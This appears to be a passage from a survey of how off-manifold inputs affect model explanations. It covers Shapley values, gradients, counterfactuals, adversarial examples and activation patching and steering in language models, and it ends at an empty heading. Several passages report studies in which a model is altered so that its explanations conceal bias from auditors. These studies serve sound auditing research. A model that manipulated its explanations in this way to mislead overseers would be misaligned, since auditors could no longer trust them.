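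Taufiq and colleagues tested the method with two features, x₁ and x₂, that had a correlation of 0.85, and a function equal to x₁. They then added 5x₂ to the function outside a region containing 99.9% of the probability. The table shows how often each method gave x₂ more credit than x₁ across 500 data points.

| Method | Original function | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | 0% | over 50% |
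| On-manifold | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

They count any credit given to x₂ as an error because the original function ignores it. By this standard, ManifoldShap is slightly less accurate on the original function and much more accurate on the altered one.

They also built deliberately biased classifiers from data on 6,172 criminal defendants and on American communities. Each classifier used only race (or a community's racial composition) for realistic inputs, and only two made-up columns, which were correlated with race, for all other inputs. Both off-manifold and on-manifold values ranked a made-up column first more often than race. The off-manifold values failed because of the splices, and the on-manifold values because of the correlation. ManifoldShap exposed the bias better, but the test favoured it because the classifier was biased in the same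 region Z that the explanation used. An auditor would have to estimate that region without the developer's help.

### Weighting outputs by probability

Instead of drawing a boundary, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, by Yeh, Lee and colleagues, multiplies each output by the probability density p of the input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) · p(x_S, x′_R).

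As in Sundararajan and Najmi's method, x′ is a reference input. An unrealistic splice has a density near zero, so the model's output there hardly matters. Yeh and colleagues prove that this value function is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms about both f and p. One axiom, robustness, requires that if |f₁ − f₂| · p is at most δ at every input, v(S) differs between the two models by at most a constant times δ. A large change to the model therefore has little effect on its explanation if the model changes only where data are rare.

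Yeh and colleagues show that conditional values fail this axiom. If the known features of a case are very unusual, v_on averages the model's outputs over a region where data are rare and the axiom allows large changes. The guarantee that Miroshnikov and colleagues proved for conditional values still holds, because it concerns the average over the population. Someone who manipulates a model can distort the on-manifold explanations of a few unusual people while leaving most explanations nearly unchanged.

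The new axioms are weaker than the old ones in that they guarantee a feature zero credit only if neither f nor p depends on it. Suppose t is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x′ is (−1, −1). Then v(∅) is −2 · ½ = −1, v({1, 2}) is 2 · ½ = 1, and the two splices have value zero because their probability is zero. The Shapley values are (1, 1) for A, B and 2x₁, so x₂ gets credit even in 2x₁, which doesn't depend on it.

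A bigger problem is that the values explain the product of f and p instead of f. They add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), not to the prediction or its distance from an average. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product. The method gives all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

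Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on census data with a network that had a built-in bias towards one sex. They trained it further to reverse its dependence on sex off the manifold, while leaving over 99% of its test predictions unchanged. The off-manifold credit for sex became negative. The conditional credit fell by more than half, although for one of the two conditional methods they had manipulated the network that estimates v_on instead of the model being explained. With density weighting, the credit fell only slightly.

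In a deletion test on photographs, where lower scores are better, density weighting scored 0.207 for the fall in f · p (the classifier's output times the data density), compared with 0.27 for the unweighted method. For the fall in f alone, density weighting scored 0.549, compared with 0.504. Density weighting is therefore better at finding pixels that make a picture both realistic and recognisable, but worse at finding the pixels that the classifier's output depends on.

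### What analysts found clear

In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, no kind of Shapley value improved the decisions of the 37 participants. Participants also reported whether they found each explanation clear or confusing, and the variant they found clearest treats all features as independent. It draws each withheld feature's value separately, from that feature's own column, so a single query can combine values from many people. This breaks even more dependencies than the usual marginal method, which copies all the withheld features from one person.

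The odds that a participant called this variant clear were 1.52 times the average for all the explanations, compared with 1.23 times for conditional values and 1.18 for marginal ones. The standard errors were 0.19 for the first figure and 0.14 for the other two, so the differences between these three could be due to chance. Filling in zeros was clearly worse, at 0.57.

Conditional values raised confidence the most. Compared with no explanation, they increased the odds of a more confident answer by a factor of 1.58, while the independent variant increased them by a factor of 1.20. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore advise caution with conditional values where overconfidence is dangerous.

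The conditional explanations may also have been less accurate than the others. The researchers trained a network to quickly approximate each kind of Shapley value. Its top-ranked feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 82% of the time for independent values, but only 63% for conditional values.

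## Gradient explanations and counterfactual explanations

Shapley values, shuffling and deletion tests all run a model on altered inputs. A gradient explanation requires only the model's slope at the original input, which software can compute exactly. It can still depend on the model's behavior off the manifold, because the slope describes how the output would change if the input moved, and most directions an input can move in lead off the manifold.

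### The tangent and normal parts of a gradient

The gradient of f at x is the list of its partial derivatives, ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ). If the input moves by a short step u, the output changes by about ∇f(x)·u, the sum of each derivative times the change in its feature. For an image classifier, the derivatives form a picture of how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted class.

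Where the manifold is smooth, any gradient is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. The tangent part determines how the output responds to short steps along the manifold. The normal part doesn't affect this response because it is at right angles to those steps.

In the equal-features example, the gradients of models A and B are simply their weights:

- A: (1.6, 0.4) = (1, 1) + (0.6, −0.6)
- B: (0.5, 1.5) = (1, 1) + (−0.5, 0.5)

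The tangent part is (1, 1) for both, because both outputs rise by 2 when t rises by 1. The normal parts are left over from the starting weights, since training never changes w₁ − w₂.

The same holds on curved manifolds. If two models agree everywhere on the manifold, their difference is zero along it, so their gradients can differ only in the part normal to the manifold. For example, the models x₃ and x₁x₂ both predict the weight of every tile. At the tile (2, 3, 6) their gradients are (0, 0, 1) and (3, 2, 0), so area gets all the credit in the first explanation and none in the second. Both gradients have the same tangent part, (0.21, 0.14, 0.93).

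For a 784-pixel digit with an intrinsic dimension of 152, the data hardly constrain the gradient in the 632 directions normal to the manifold. This may be why the gradients of ordinary image classifiers tend to look like noise.

### Attributions close to the tangent directions

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that attributions are more structured and explanatory the closer they are to the tangent directions. To test this, they needed pictures whose tangent directions they knew. They trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each picture into a few numbers and a decoder network turns such numbers back into a picture. They then generated a dataset of new pictures by feeding random numbers to the decoder. These pictures lie on a manifold that the decoder defines, and the decoder's derivatives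 give the tangent directions at each one.

Their generated digits had 1,024 pixels and an intrinsic dimension of 10. Some kinds of images, including small photographs, chest X-rays and retinal images, were too complex to generate from so few numbers. For these, they passed real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions.

One way to score an attribution is to divide the length of its part tangent to the manifold by its total length. The score is 0.86 for model A's gradient, 0.89 for model B's, and only 0.09 for that of a model with weights (−10, 12). A random direction scores about √(d/n), where d is the dimension of the manifold and n that of the input space, which is 0.1 for the generated digits. The gradients of a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy scored 0.31 on average, and a gradient with that score has about 90% of its squared length normal to the manifold.

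Several popular methods modify the gradient. Input × Gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients averages gradients along a path. All three scored higher than the plain gradient on each of the six datasets. Input × Gradient scored 0.40 on the generated digits. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds normal directions but no tangent ones, every method's score fell.

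Bordt and colleagues also showed people pairs of these attribution pictures without telling them what the pictures were. In 580 of 600 comparisons, people found the tangent part of an attribution more structured than the normal part, and nobody chose the normal part. The preference was weaker between whole attributions of the same digit, with average scores of 0.38 and 0.32. People chose the higher-scoring one 315 times and the other 143 times. For photographs, they thought Input × Gradient highlighted the object better than the plain gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and worse in 36.

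These questions measured how the attributions looked, not whether people learned anything about the classifier. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Bordt and colleagues claimed more cautiously that such attributions align better with human perception.

An attribution can even look good without using the model. Bordt and colleagues ranked the pixels of the generated digits only by how closely each pixel's direction lies along the manifold, and this ranking did better than every explanation method in the remove-and-retrain test. A random tangent direction also looks structured. The researchers therefore consider alignment with the manifold a necessary condition at most, and require that an explanation also depend on the model.

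Whether alignment is necessary depends on the explanation's purpose. If we keep only the tangent part of each gradient, the models with weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−10, 12) all get the explanation (1, 1). This correctly describes how the models respond to real inputs, but it doesn't show when weights nearly cancel, and on-manifold Shapley values have the same limitation.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment either. Bordt and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a network can classify every test case correctly while its gradient is tangent to the manifold at almost half of the data points and normal to it at almost half. On the generated digits, a network's gradients started at the random level, moved towards the tangent directions early in training, and then moved away again as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered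 to fool it, prevented this decline and raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.68.

### Robustness off the manifold

Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction alike, so it is not obvious why it should have this effect. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

They first show that a nearly tangent gradient is equivalent to low sensitivity off the manifold. If we add a little random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the mean squared change in the output is about σ²‖∇f‖², where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. If we keep only the normal part of the noise, the change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's normal part. The ratio of the second change to the first is the share of the gradient's squared length that is normal, which is 0.26 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.99 for weights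 (−10, 12). This holds for small noise. On a curved manifold, a larger step in a normal direction might land on another part of the manifold.

Suppose training penalises the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its tangent and normal parts. A classifier needs the tangent part to tell the classes apart, so shrinking it makes the classifier fit the data less well, but shrinking the normal part doesn't affect the fit. Weight decay has the same effect on A and B, moving their weights towards (1, 1). For neural networks this argument is informal, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

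But their experiments support it. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 using three kinds of robust training, each at a range of strengths. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to normal changes than to tangent ones. As the strength increased, sensitivity to normal changes fell while sensitivity to tangent changes stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

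They also used a diffusion model to estimate the direction in which pictures of a given class become more probable, and compared the classifiers' gradients with that direction. The gradients resembled it most at intermediate levels of robustness. More robustness therefore doesn't always make a gradient easier to interpret, because it can remove sensitivity that the classifier needs.

Some tangent directions are also irrelevant to the label. For example, the lawn behind a dog can change realistically without changing the label. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradient of the best possible classifier would have no component in these directions. They tested this by adding the letter A to pictures of digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

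The data define the best possible classifier only on the manifold, so its gradient is undefined in the normal directions. In their theory, Srinivas and colleagues chose to define it by adding noise to the data, and extending the data differently could give a different gradient.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient at a single point can miss important features. If a classifier is already almost certain, a small change to any pixel hardly affects its output, so every derivative is close to zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, addresses this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black picture, and averaging the gradients along the straight line from there to x:

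IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + s(x − x′)) ds.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The straight line generally leaves a curved manifold. The point halfway from (0, 0, 0) to the tile (2, 3, 6) is (1, 1.5, 3), but a tile with sides 1 and 1.5 has an area of 1.5, not 3. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) object that, for pictures, the line changes all the pixels at the same rate, as if they were independent.

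Their method follows a path along an estimated manifold instead. They train a variational autoencoder and find the geodesic between the baseline and the input, the shortest path that stays among pictures the decoder can produce. In their example with a photograph of a dog, the area around the nose appears first, then the rest.

The method reduced infidelity from 7.65 to 1.86 on photographs of pets and from 15.26 to 3.46 on photographs of flowers. Infidelity is the squared error when we use an attribution to predict how the output changes after a disturbance to the input. The explanations also changed less when someone altered a picture specifically to distort its explanation, but those alterations targeted ordinary integrated gradients, not the new method.

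The set-up favoured the new method in other ways too. Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on pictures that the autoencoder had restored, so the classifiers' training data lay on the autoencoder's manifold. They also had to add plain black and white pictures to the autoencoder's training data, because otherwise it could not reproduce the baselines. The baseline where each path starts is therefore on the estimated manifold only because they added such pictures.

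Attributions can depend on off-manifold behaviour even when the path stays on the manifold. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the diagonal, but integrated gradients along it are (1.6, 0.4) for A and (0.5, 1.5) for B. A step along the diagonal changes both features, and the data determine only the total effect. The method divides this effect between the features by using each partial derivative separately, so the attributions include the normal part of the gradient.

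Researchers can also adjust the baseline. *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza et al., 2024) proposes choosing the baseline that brings the attribution closest to the tangent directions. For model A, every baseline on the diagonal gives attributions in the ratio 1.6 to 0.4, so choosing among them doesn't help. Getting closer to the tangent direction requires comparing the input with an unrealistic point off the manifold, such as (0, −3), which gives the tangent attribution (1.6, 1.6).

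Other variants change the path without learning a manifold. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several. One changes the features with small derivatives first, another starts with a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it, and a third takes the shortest path under a distance computed from the model's derivatives. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that an earlier method used nearest neighbours in the data to avoid computing gradients at unfamiliar inputs.

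### The nearest input with a different output

A counterfactual explanation answers a more practical question than an attribution does. It presents the closest alternative input that would have received a different prediction, such as the same loan application with a salary 1,000 euros higher. A common way to find it is to search for the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y),

where y is the desired output. The first term measures how far x′ is from the original input x, and the second measures how far the model's output is from y. The number λ sets their relative importance. With a large λ, the search returns an input whose output is very close to y.

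Suppose we want to raise the output at (1, 1) from 2 to 4. If d is straight-line distance and λ is very large, the search moves the input along the gradient until the output reaches 4.

| Input | Distance from (1, 1) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.18, 1.29), nearest for A | 1.21 | 4 | 3.03 |
| (1.4, 2.2), nearest for B | 1.26 | 3.12 | 4 |
| (2, 2), nearest on the manifold | 1.41 | 4 | 4 |

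The nearest counterfactuals for models A and B are both off the manifold, and neither works for the other model. The realistic counterfactual is slightly further away and works for every model that fits the data.

A different measure of distance can make this worse. People can take in only a few changes at once, so designers often measure distance by adding up the absolute changes, which favours altering few features. With this measure, the nearest answers are (2.25, 1) for A and (1, 2.33) for B, further from the diagonal than before. Freiesleben suggests that in simple tables of data, changing few features often preserves the dependencies between them. This is plausible when the features are only loosely related, but not when they always move together.

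Several counterfactuals may also be equally close to the original input. For a model with weights (1, 1), the inputs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) tie by this measure. Only (2, 2) is realistic, but the objective does not favour it. Freiesleben considers it an open question which of the tied counterfactuals an explanation should present.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The objective that produces counterfactual explanations for loan applications usually produces adversarial examples for images. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

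Freiesleben disagrees and draws two distinctions. The main one is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. The perfect classifier he imagines has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9. The other distinction is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

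The second requirement matters because extra changes can mislead. Suppose a model ignores sex and would approve an applicant's loan if they had 1,000 euros more. An application with 1,000 euros more and a different sex would also succeed, but someone who read it as an explanation would conclude that sex had affected the decision.

An input's true label depends on the facts it describes as well as on its numbers. In the pet example, the bank would approve an applicant with one pet and 28,000 euros if she had two more pets. Her new application is accurate if she gets the pets, but if she only claims to have them, she deceives the bank with exactly the same input. Model A's nearest answer (2.18, 1.29) is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, because it has no true label for the model to get wrong.

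The answers for images are nearly always misclassified. Freiesleben's explanation is that realistic images fill a tiny part of the input space and images of different classes are far apart, but the classifier assigns one of a few classes to every point in between. The nearest point with a different class is therefore likely to be in a region where the classifier had no training data and its classification is unreliable. Tables with a few features have less of this unexplored space, and designers of explanation methods for tables often add constraints that keep the search near the data.

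### Where adversarial examples lie

Freiesleben's account draws on a longer debate about why adversarial examples exist. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples occupy regions of very low probability within the manifold, so a test set almost never contains one. The next year, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that many networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to hundreds of pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

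Tanay and Griffin argued in reply in 2016 that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. In their view, adversarial examples lie slightly outside the data, near a decision boundary that is tilted towards the manifold. To see the effect of a tilt in the equal-features example, suppose a classifier approves every input for which the model's output is at least 4. For every model that fits the data, the boundary crosses the diagonal at (2, 2), which is 1.41 away from (1, 1). With weights (1, 1), the boundary is perpendicular to the diagonal, so (2, 2) is also the boundary's nearest point to (1, 1). With weights (−10, 12), the boundary is almost parallel to the diagonal, and its nearest point, (0.92, 1.10), is only 0.13 away.

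In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people don't notice or use. On this account, the network has learned something true about the data, and its answers on these examples are errors only by human standards.

Later work supports the view that many adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues proved that such examples exist for networks trained on data from flat manifolds. Robust training removes the part of the gradient normal to the manifold, which also fits this view.

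These results don't rule out the account by Ilyas and colleagues. In Haldar and colleagues' model, small offsets in the normal directions help predict the class, so the network is responding to real patterns when it is sensitive to them, though this sensitivity also produces adversarial examples. The evidence also doesn't show that every adversarial example is off the manifold. Freiesleben thinks the dangerous ones are often realistic inputs that happened to be missing from the training data.

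### Searching among realistic inputs

FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, looks for realistic counterfactuals by moving only between real data points. It links each point to its near neighbours and searches for the shortest route through these links to a point with the desired prediction. A rejected applicant then sees a series of people, each similar to the one before, that ends with someone the model approves. The method needs enough data to connect the applicant to that person.

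Another way is to search in the coordinates of a generative model. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) do this in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* using a normalizing flow, a network that converts data points into latent coordinates and back without losing information. They convert the input x into coordinates z, change z in small steps that raise the score of the desired class, and convert the result back.

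This helps because the flow stretches the thin manifold out evenly in its own coordinates. Suppose the two equal features have a little noise, and a flow has learned that x₁ = z₁ + 0.01z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − 0.01z₂. Changing z₁ moves the point along the diagonal, and changing z₂ moves it off. In these coordinates, model A's gradient is (2, 0.012) and model B's is (2, −0.01), so a step along either gradient changes almost only z₁. Starting from (1, 1), both searches end very close to (2, 2). Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained flow, the movement off the manifold vanishes as the data become thinner.

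They first tested the method on points along a spiral in three dimensions, with one class in the upper half and another in the lower half. They ran 1,000 searches in the input space and 1,000 using the flow, all of which reached the desired class. The median distance from the spiral was 2.34 for the searches in the input space and 0.01 for those using the flow.

With images, they turned fours into nines, made people's hair blond, enlarged the hearts in chest X-rays, and changed the number of pedestrians in pictures of a shopping mall. The results kept most of each original picture. The nines, for example, had the same slant and stroke width as the fours, but the gap at the top had closed. Simpler classifiers that the researchers had trained separately assigned the new label far more often than they did for adversarial examples. For the portraits, adversarial examples were close to the originals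 in pixels but far from them in the flow's coordinates, which is further evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

A flow needs a lot of memory for large pictures, so Dombrowski and colleagues also tried other generators, which lose some information. In one portrait the generator failed to reproduce an arm, and busy backgrounds often changed. A viewer could mistake these changes for part of the explanation. A diffusion model can also guide the search by removing noise from the picture between steps, which pulls it back towards the manifold.

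Dombrowski and colleagues compared their method with a similar one that adds a penalty for differing from the original picture. The penalty produced closer counterfactuals, but the separately trained classifier agreed with them less often. So there is some trade-off between the closeness that defines a counterfactual and the realism that makes it understandable.

### Manifolds from causal models

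A realistic counterfactual may still be useless as advice. Freiesleben points out that someone advised to earn 5,000 euros more may need years to do so, and by then the application may be rejected because of the applicant's age or because the bank now uses a different model. To give useful advice, we need to know what else changes when a person changes one thing.

*On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) combines causal knowledge with the geometry of the data. A structural causal model computes each feature from its causes and its own background variable. For example, savings might depend on income plus a personal tendency to save. If we change the background variable for income, the equations change savings as well, so the result preserves the dependence between them. Researchers call this *backtracking*. An intervention instead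 sets a feature directly and recalculates only the features it affects, so setting savings would leave income unchanged.

Each feature has its own background variable, so the manifold in this framework has as many dimensions as the input space and is not a thin surface. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues represent realism by stretching distances where the data are sparse, so short paths have to pass through common kinds of cases.

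They tested the method on census data and on records of criminal defendants. To measure distance along the manifold, they estimated the density of the data without using the causal model. The table gives average distances for counterfactuals on the census data. The REVISE method searches in the coordinates of a variational autoencoder.

| Method | Straight-line distance, linear classifier | Distance along the manifold, linear classifier | Distance along the manifold, neural network |
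|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 1.65 | 7.38 | 3.83 |
| FACE | 1.85 | 3.29 | 5.01 |
| REVISE | 2.18 | 5.64 | 3.87 |
| Backtracking | 1.69 | 3.12 | 3.51 |
| Causal manifold | 1.70–1.71 | 2.75–2.79 | 3.25–3.64 |

For the linear classifier, the causal manifold cut the distance along the manifold by more than 60% and hardly increased the straight-line distance. For the neural network, the gains were much smaller, and FACE did worse than a plain search.

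For recourse, where the method recommends interventions, the gains were large with both classifiers. With the linear classifier, the distance along the manifold fell from 2.68 under an earlier causal method to between 1.09 and 1.29, while the recommended change grew only from 1.49 to 1.58. With the neural network, the distance fell from 3.47 to between 0.86 and 1.13.

These results rely on causal diagrams taken from earlier work and assume that the effect of each background variable is added to the effect of the causes. If the diagram is wrong, the advice can be wrong even when the counterfactual looks realistic.

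### What a plausible counterfactual can hide

A search that stays on the manifold can still reveal a flaw that affects real inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a classifier meant to distinguish circles from squares, in a dataset where the circles are always twice as large. If the classifier has learned to use size instead of shape, its counterfactuals will be larger squares and smaller circles. An attribution that highlights the whole shape would not show that the classifier relies on size.

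But a search restricted to the manifold can't reveal a flaw that appears only off it. The realistic counterfactual is (2, 2) for both the model with weights (1, 1) and the model with weights (−10, 12). An unrestricted search returns (2, 2) for the first model and (0.92, 1.10) for the second. The second result would be strange advice, but it shows that a disagreement of less than 0.2 between two thermometers is enough to double the model's output.

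Something similar happened with the pictures of the shopping mall. When Dombrowski and colleagues searched for a higher pedestrian count without a generative model, their network counted pedestrians where there were none, but a second, separately trained network did not. On the realistic counterfactuals, the two networks gave similar counts. The researchers take this agreement as a sign of quality, which it is when the goal is to explain what the network has learned about pedestrians. But an explanation on which both networks agree reveals little about the faults of either one, so an engineer deciding whether to install the first network would learn more from the pictures it got wrong.

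## Interventions on a network's internal activations

To study how a network computes its output, researchers often overwrite some of its internal activations instead of changing its input. The new activations can also lie off a manifold, because each layer accepts any list of numbers of the right length, but real inputs produce only some of those lists.

### The manifold of activations

The first layers of a deep network turn an input x into a list of numbers h, the activations at the last of those layers, and the remaining layers turn h into the output. If we draw x from a population of inputs, every layer has its own population of activations, with its own support. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer's activation manifold as the part of its space in which activations occur in practice, and notes that it is much smaller than the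 whole space.

For example, suppose a network's first layer computes x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 3x₁ from the two equal features. Every real input gives activations of the form (2t, 0, 3t), which lie on a line in three-dimensional space. The second layer can process any three numbers, but during training it received only points on this line. The data therefore don't determine its outputs elsewhere, just as they don't determine the outputs of models A and B at (1, 0).

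In a language model, each layer has one such list, or vector, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the natural activations are isolated points and "manifold" is again a loose term. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that researchers can learn a useful low-dimensional approximation, and does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists.

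### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the first run, then repeats the second run, replacing the vector at one layer and one token position with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to change the answer. If the output stays the same, the relevant information is somewhere else. A researcher can also patch just part of a vector, such as a single number.

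Steering changes the activations h to h + λv, where v is a fixed vector and λ sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the mean activations for two kinds of prompt, such as polite and rude ones.

Researchers who use these experiments to learn how a network normally works must assume that the network could be in the altered state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often don't test this assumption, and mentions experiments that multiplied natural values by up to 15. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also lists unnatural internal states among the main risks of patching.

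Taken strictly, the assumption is nearly always false. Even if we copy a whole natural vector from the Eiffel Tower run, the other positions keep their activations from the Colosseum run, so the network's full state mixes activations from both runs. For steering, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that the altered vector almost surely differs from every vector that a prompt could produce. Prompts can produce only countably many vectors, and for a match, adding v would have to move one of them exactly onto another.

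But even an error in the tenth decimal place would violate exact equality. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones, which matters more for whether later layers process them normally.

### Swapping one coordinate

Grant and colleagues give a simple example of how patching can move activations off a manifold. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. If we take the first coordinate from one point in the disc, (r, 0), and the second from another, (0, r), the result is (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

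Such extreme pairs are uncommon. If both points come uniformly from the disc, a swap lands outside it with probability ½ − 4/π², or about 9%. Swaps leave a thinner set much more often. If the activations lie only on the circle around the disc, almost every swap lands off the circle.

Grant and colleagues also prove that a set contains the results of all such swaps only if it includes every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. The property fails whenever a constraint links the coordinates, as when they are a rectangle's side lengths and its area.

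They then measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations, as in steering.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few learned directions. Researchers can put the rebuilt vector in place of the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new coordinates for the activations. It chooses them so that swapping one or a few of them between two runs changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

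For each of the three methods, Grant and colleagues computed the earth mover's distance between natural and altered activations, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form the other. This distance was always larger than the baseline distance between natural activations, even though the methods often change the model's answers as intended. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because the effect of unnatural activations depends on how later layers process them.

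### Changes that later layers ignore

If the next layer uses the activations h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, adding (3, −3) to them has no effect on anything that follows. In general, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged, since W(h + v) = Wh. Such a change is harmless even if it moves the activations far off the manifold.

A change to an activation can also be harmless because later layers depend only coarsely on its value. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are equal for every real input, and the later layers use the exact value of h₁ but only the sign of h₂. Replacing the second coordinate of (5, 5) with that of (1, 1) gives (5, 1), which no real input produces. The output is still the same as for (5, 5), because h₂ is still positive.

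Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim we want to support. Adding (3, −3) doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it would mislead someone measuring how much h₁ alone contributes to the sum.

Trained language models also seem to tolerate small changes to their activations, even when later layers do not ignore those changes completely. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), small changes to natural activations have little effect on later layers, a pattern called an activation plateau. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found signs that later layers move activations back towards natural states after larger changes. In one test, they shuffled each coordinate separately among many natural activations, so each new vector combined values from many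 runs. Natural vectors usually grow in length from layer to layer, but the shuffled ones often shrank at first, then grew at nearly the natural rate after more layers.

An altered activation can return to a natural region without regaining its original meaning. Finlayson and colleagues describe the natural region as a cluster of basins, each of which draws in nearby activations, and they think steering works by moving a vector from one basin to another. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3, they moved the activations for the first token of an answer into a basin associated with refusing requests. The model then refused a harmless request, and its activations for the following tokens also fell in the refusal basin.

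### A decision that flips through a silent unit

The harmful case is one where the altered activations switch on a part of the network that real inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit to show this. It takes four activations (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) and computes three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit's score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. The only natural activation vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

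The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). An experimenter who thinks this vector represents "being in class A" would add it to the two class B vectors and check whether the decision changes.

| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
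| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both decisions flip to class A, but only the second flip involves a unit that normally produces this decision. The first altered vector gets its whole score from u₃, which is zero for every natural input, while the second gets its score from u₁, which the circuit also uses for a real member of class A.

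Distance from the natural activations can't distinguish the two flips. Each altered vector is √0.75, or about 0.87, away from the nearest natural one.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered activations back into the convex hull of class A, which here is the line segment between its two natural vectors. This moves both altered vectors to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is 0, so neither decision flips any more. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the manifold. However, the new point is also off the manifold, because it is the average of two class A vectors and the circuit assigns it to class B. The correction removes the flip through u₁ as well as the one through u₃.

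An altered state can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number c that stands for the context. When c is 0, the first altered vector gets class A, as the experimenter hoped. When c is 0.9, it gets class C, although every natural vector still gets A or B. An experimenter who tested only c = 0 would miss this, and nobody can test a language model in every context.

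### Steering along a curve of weekdays

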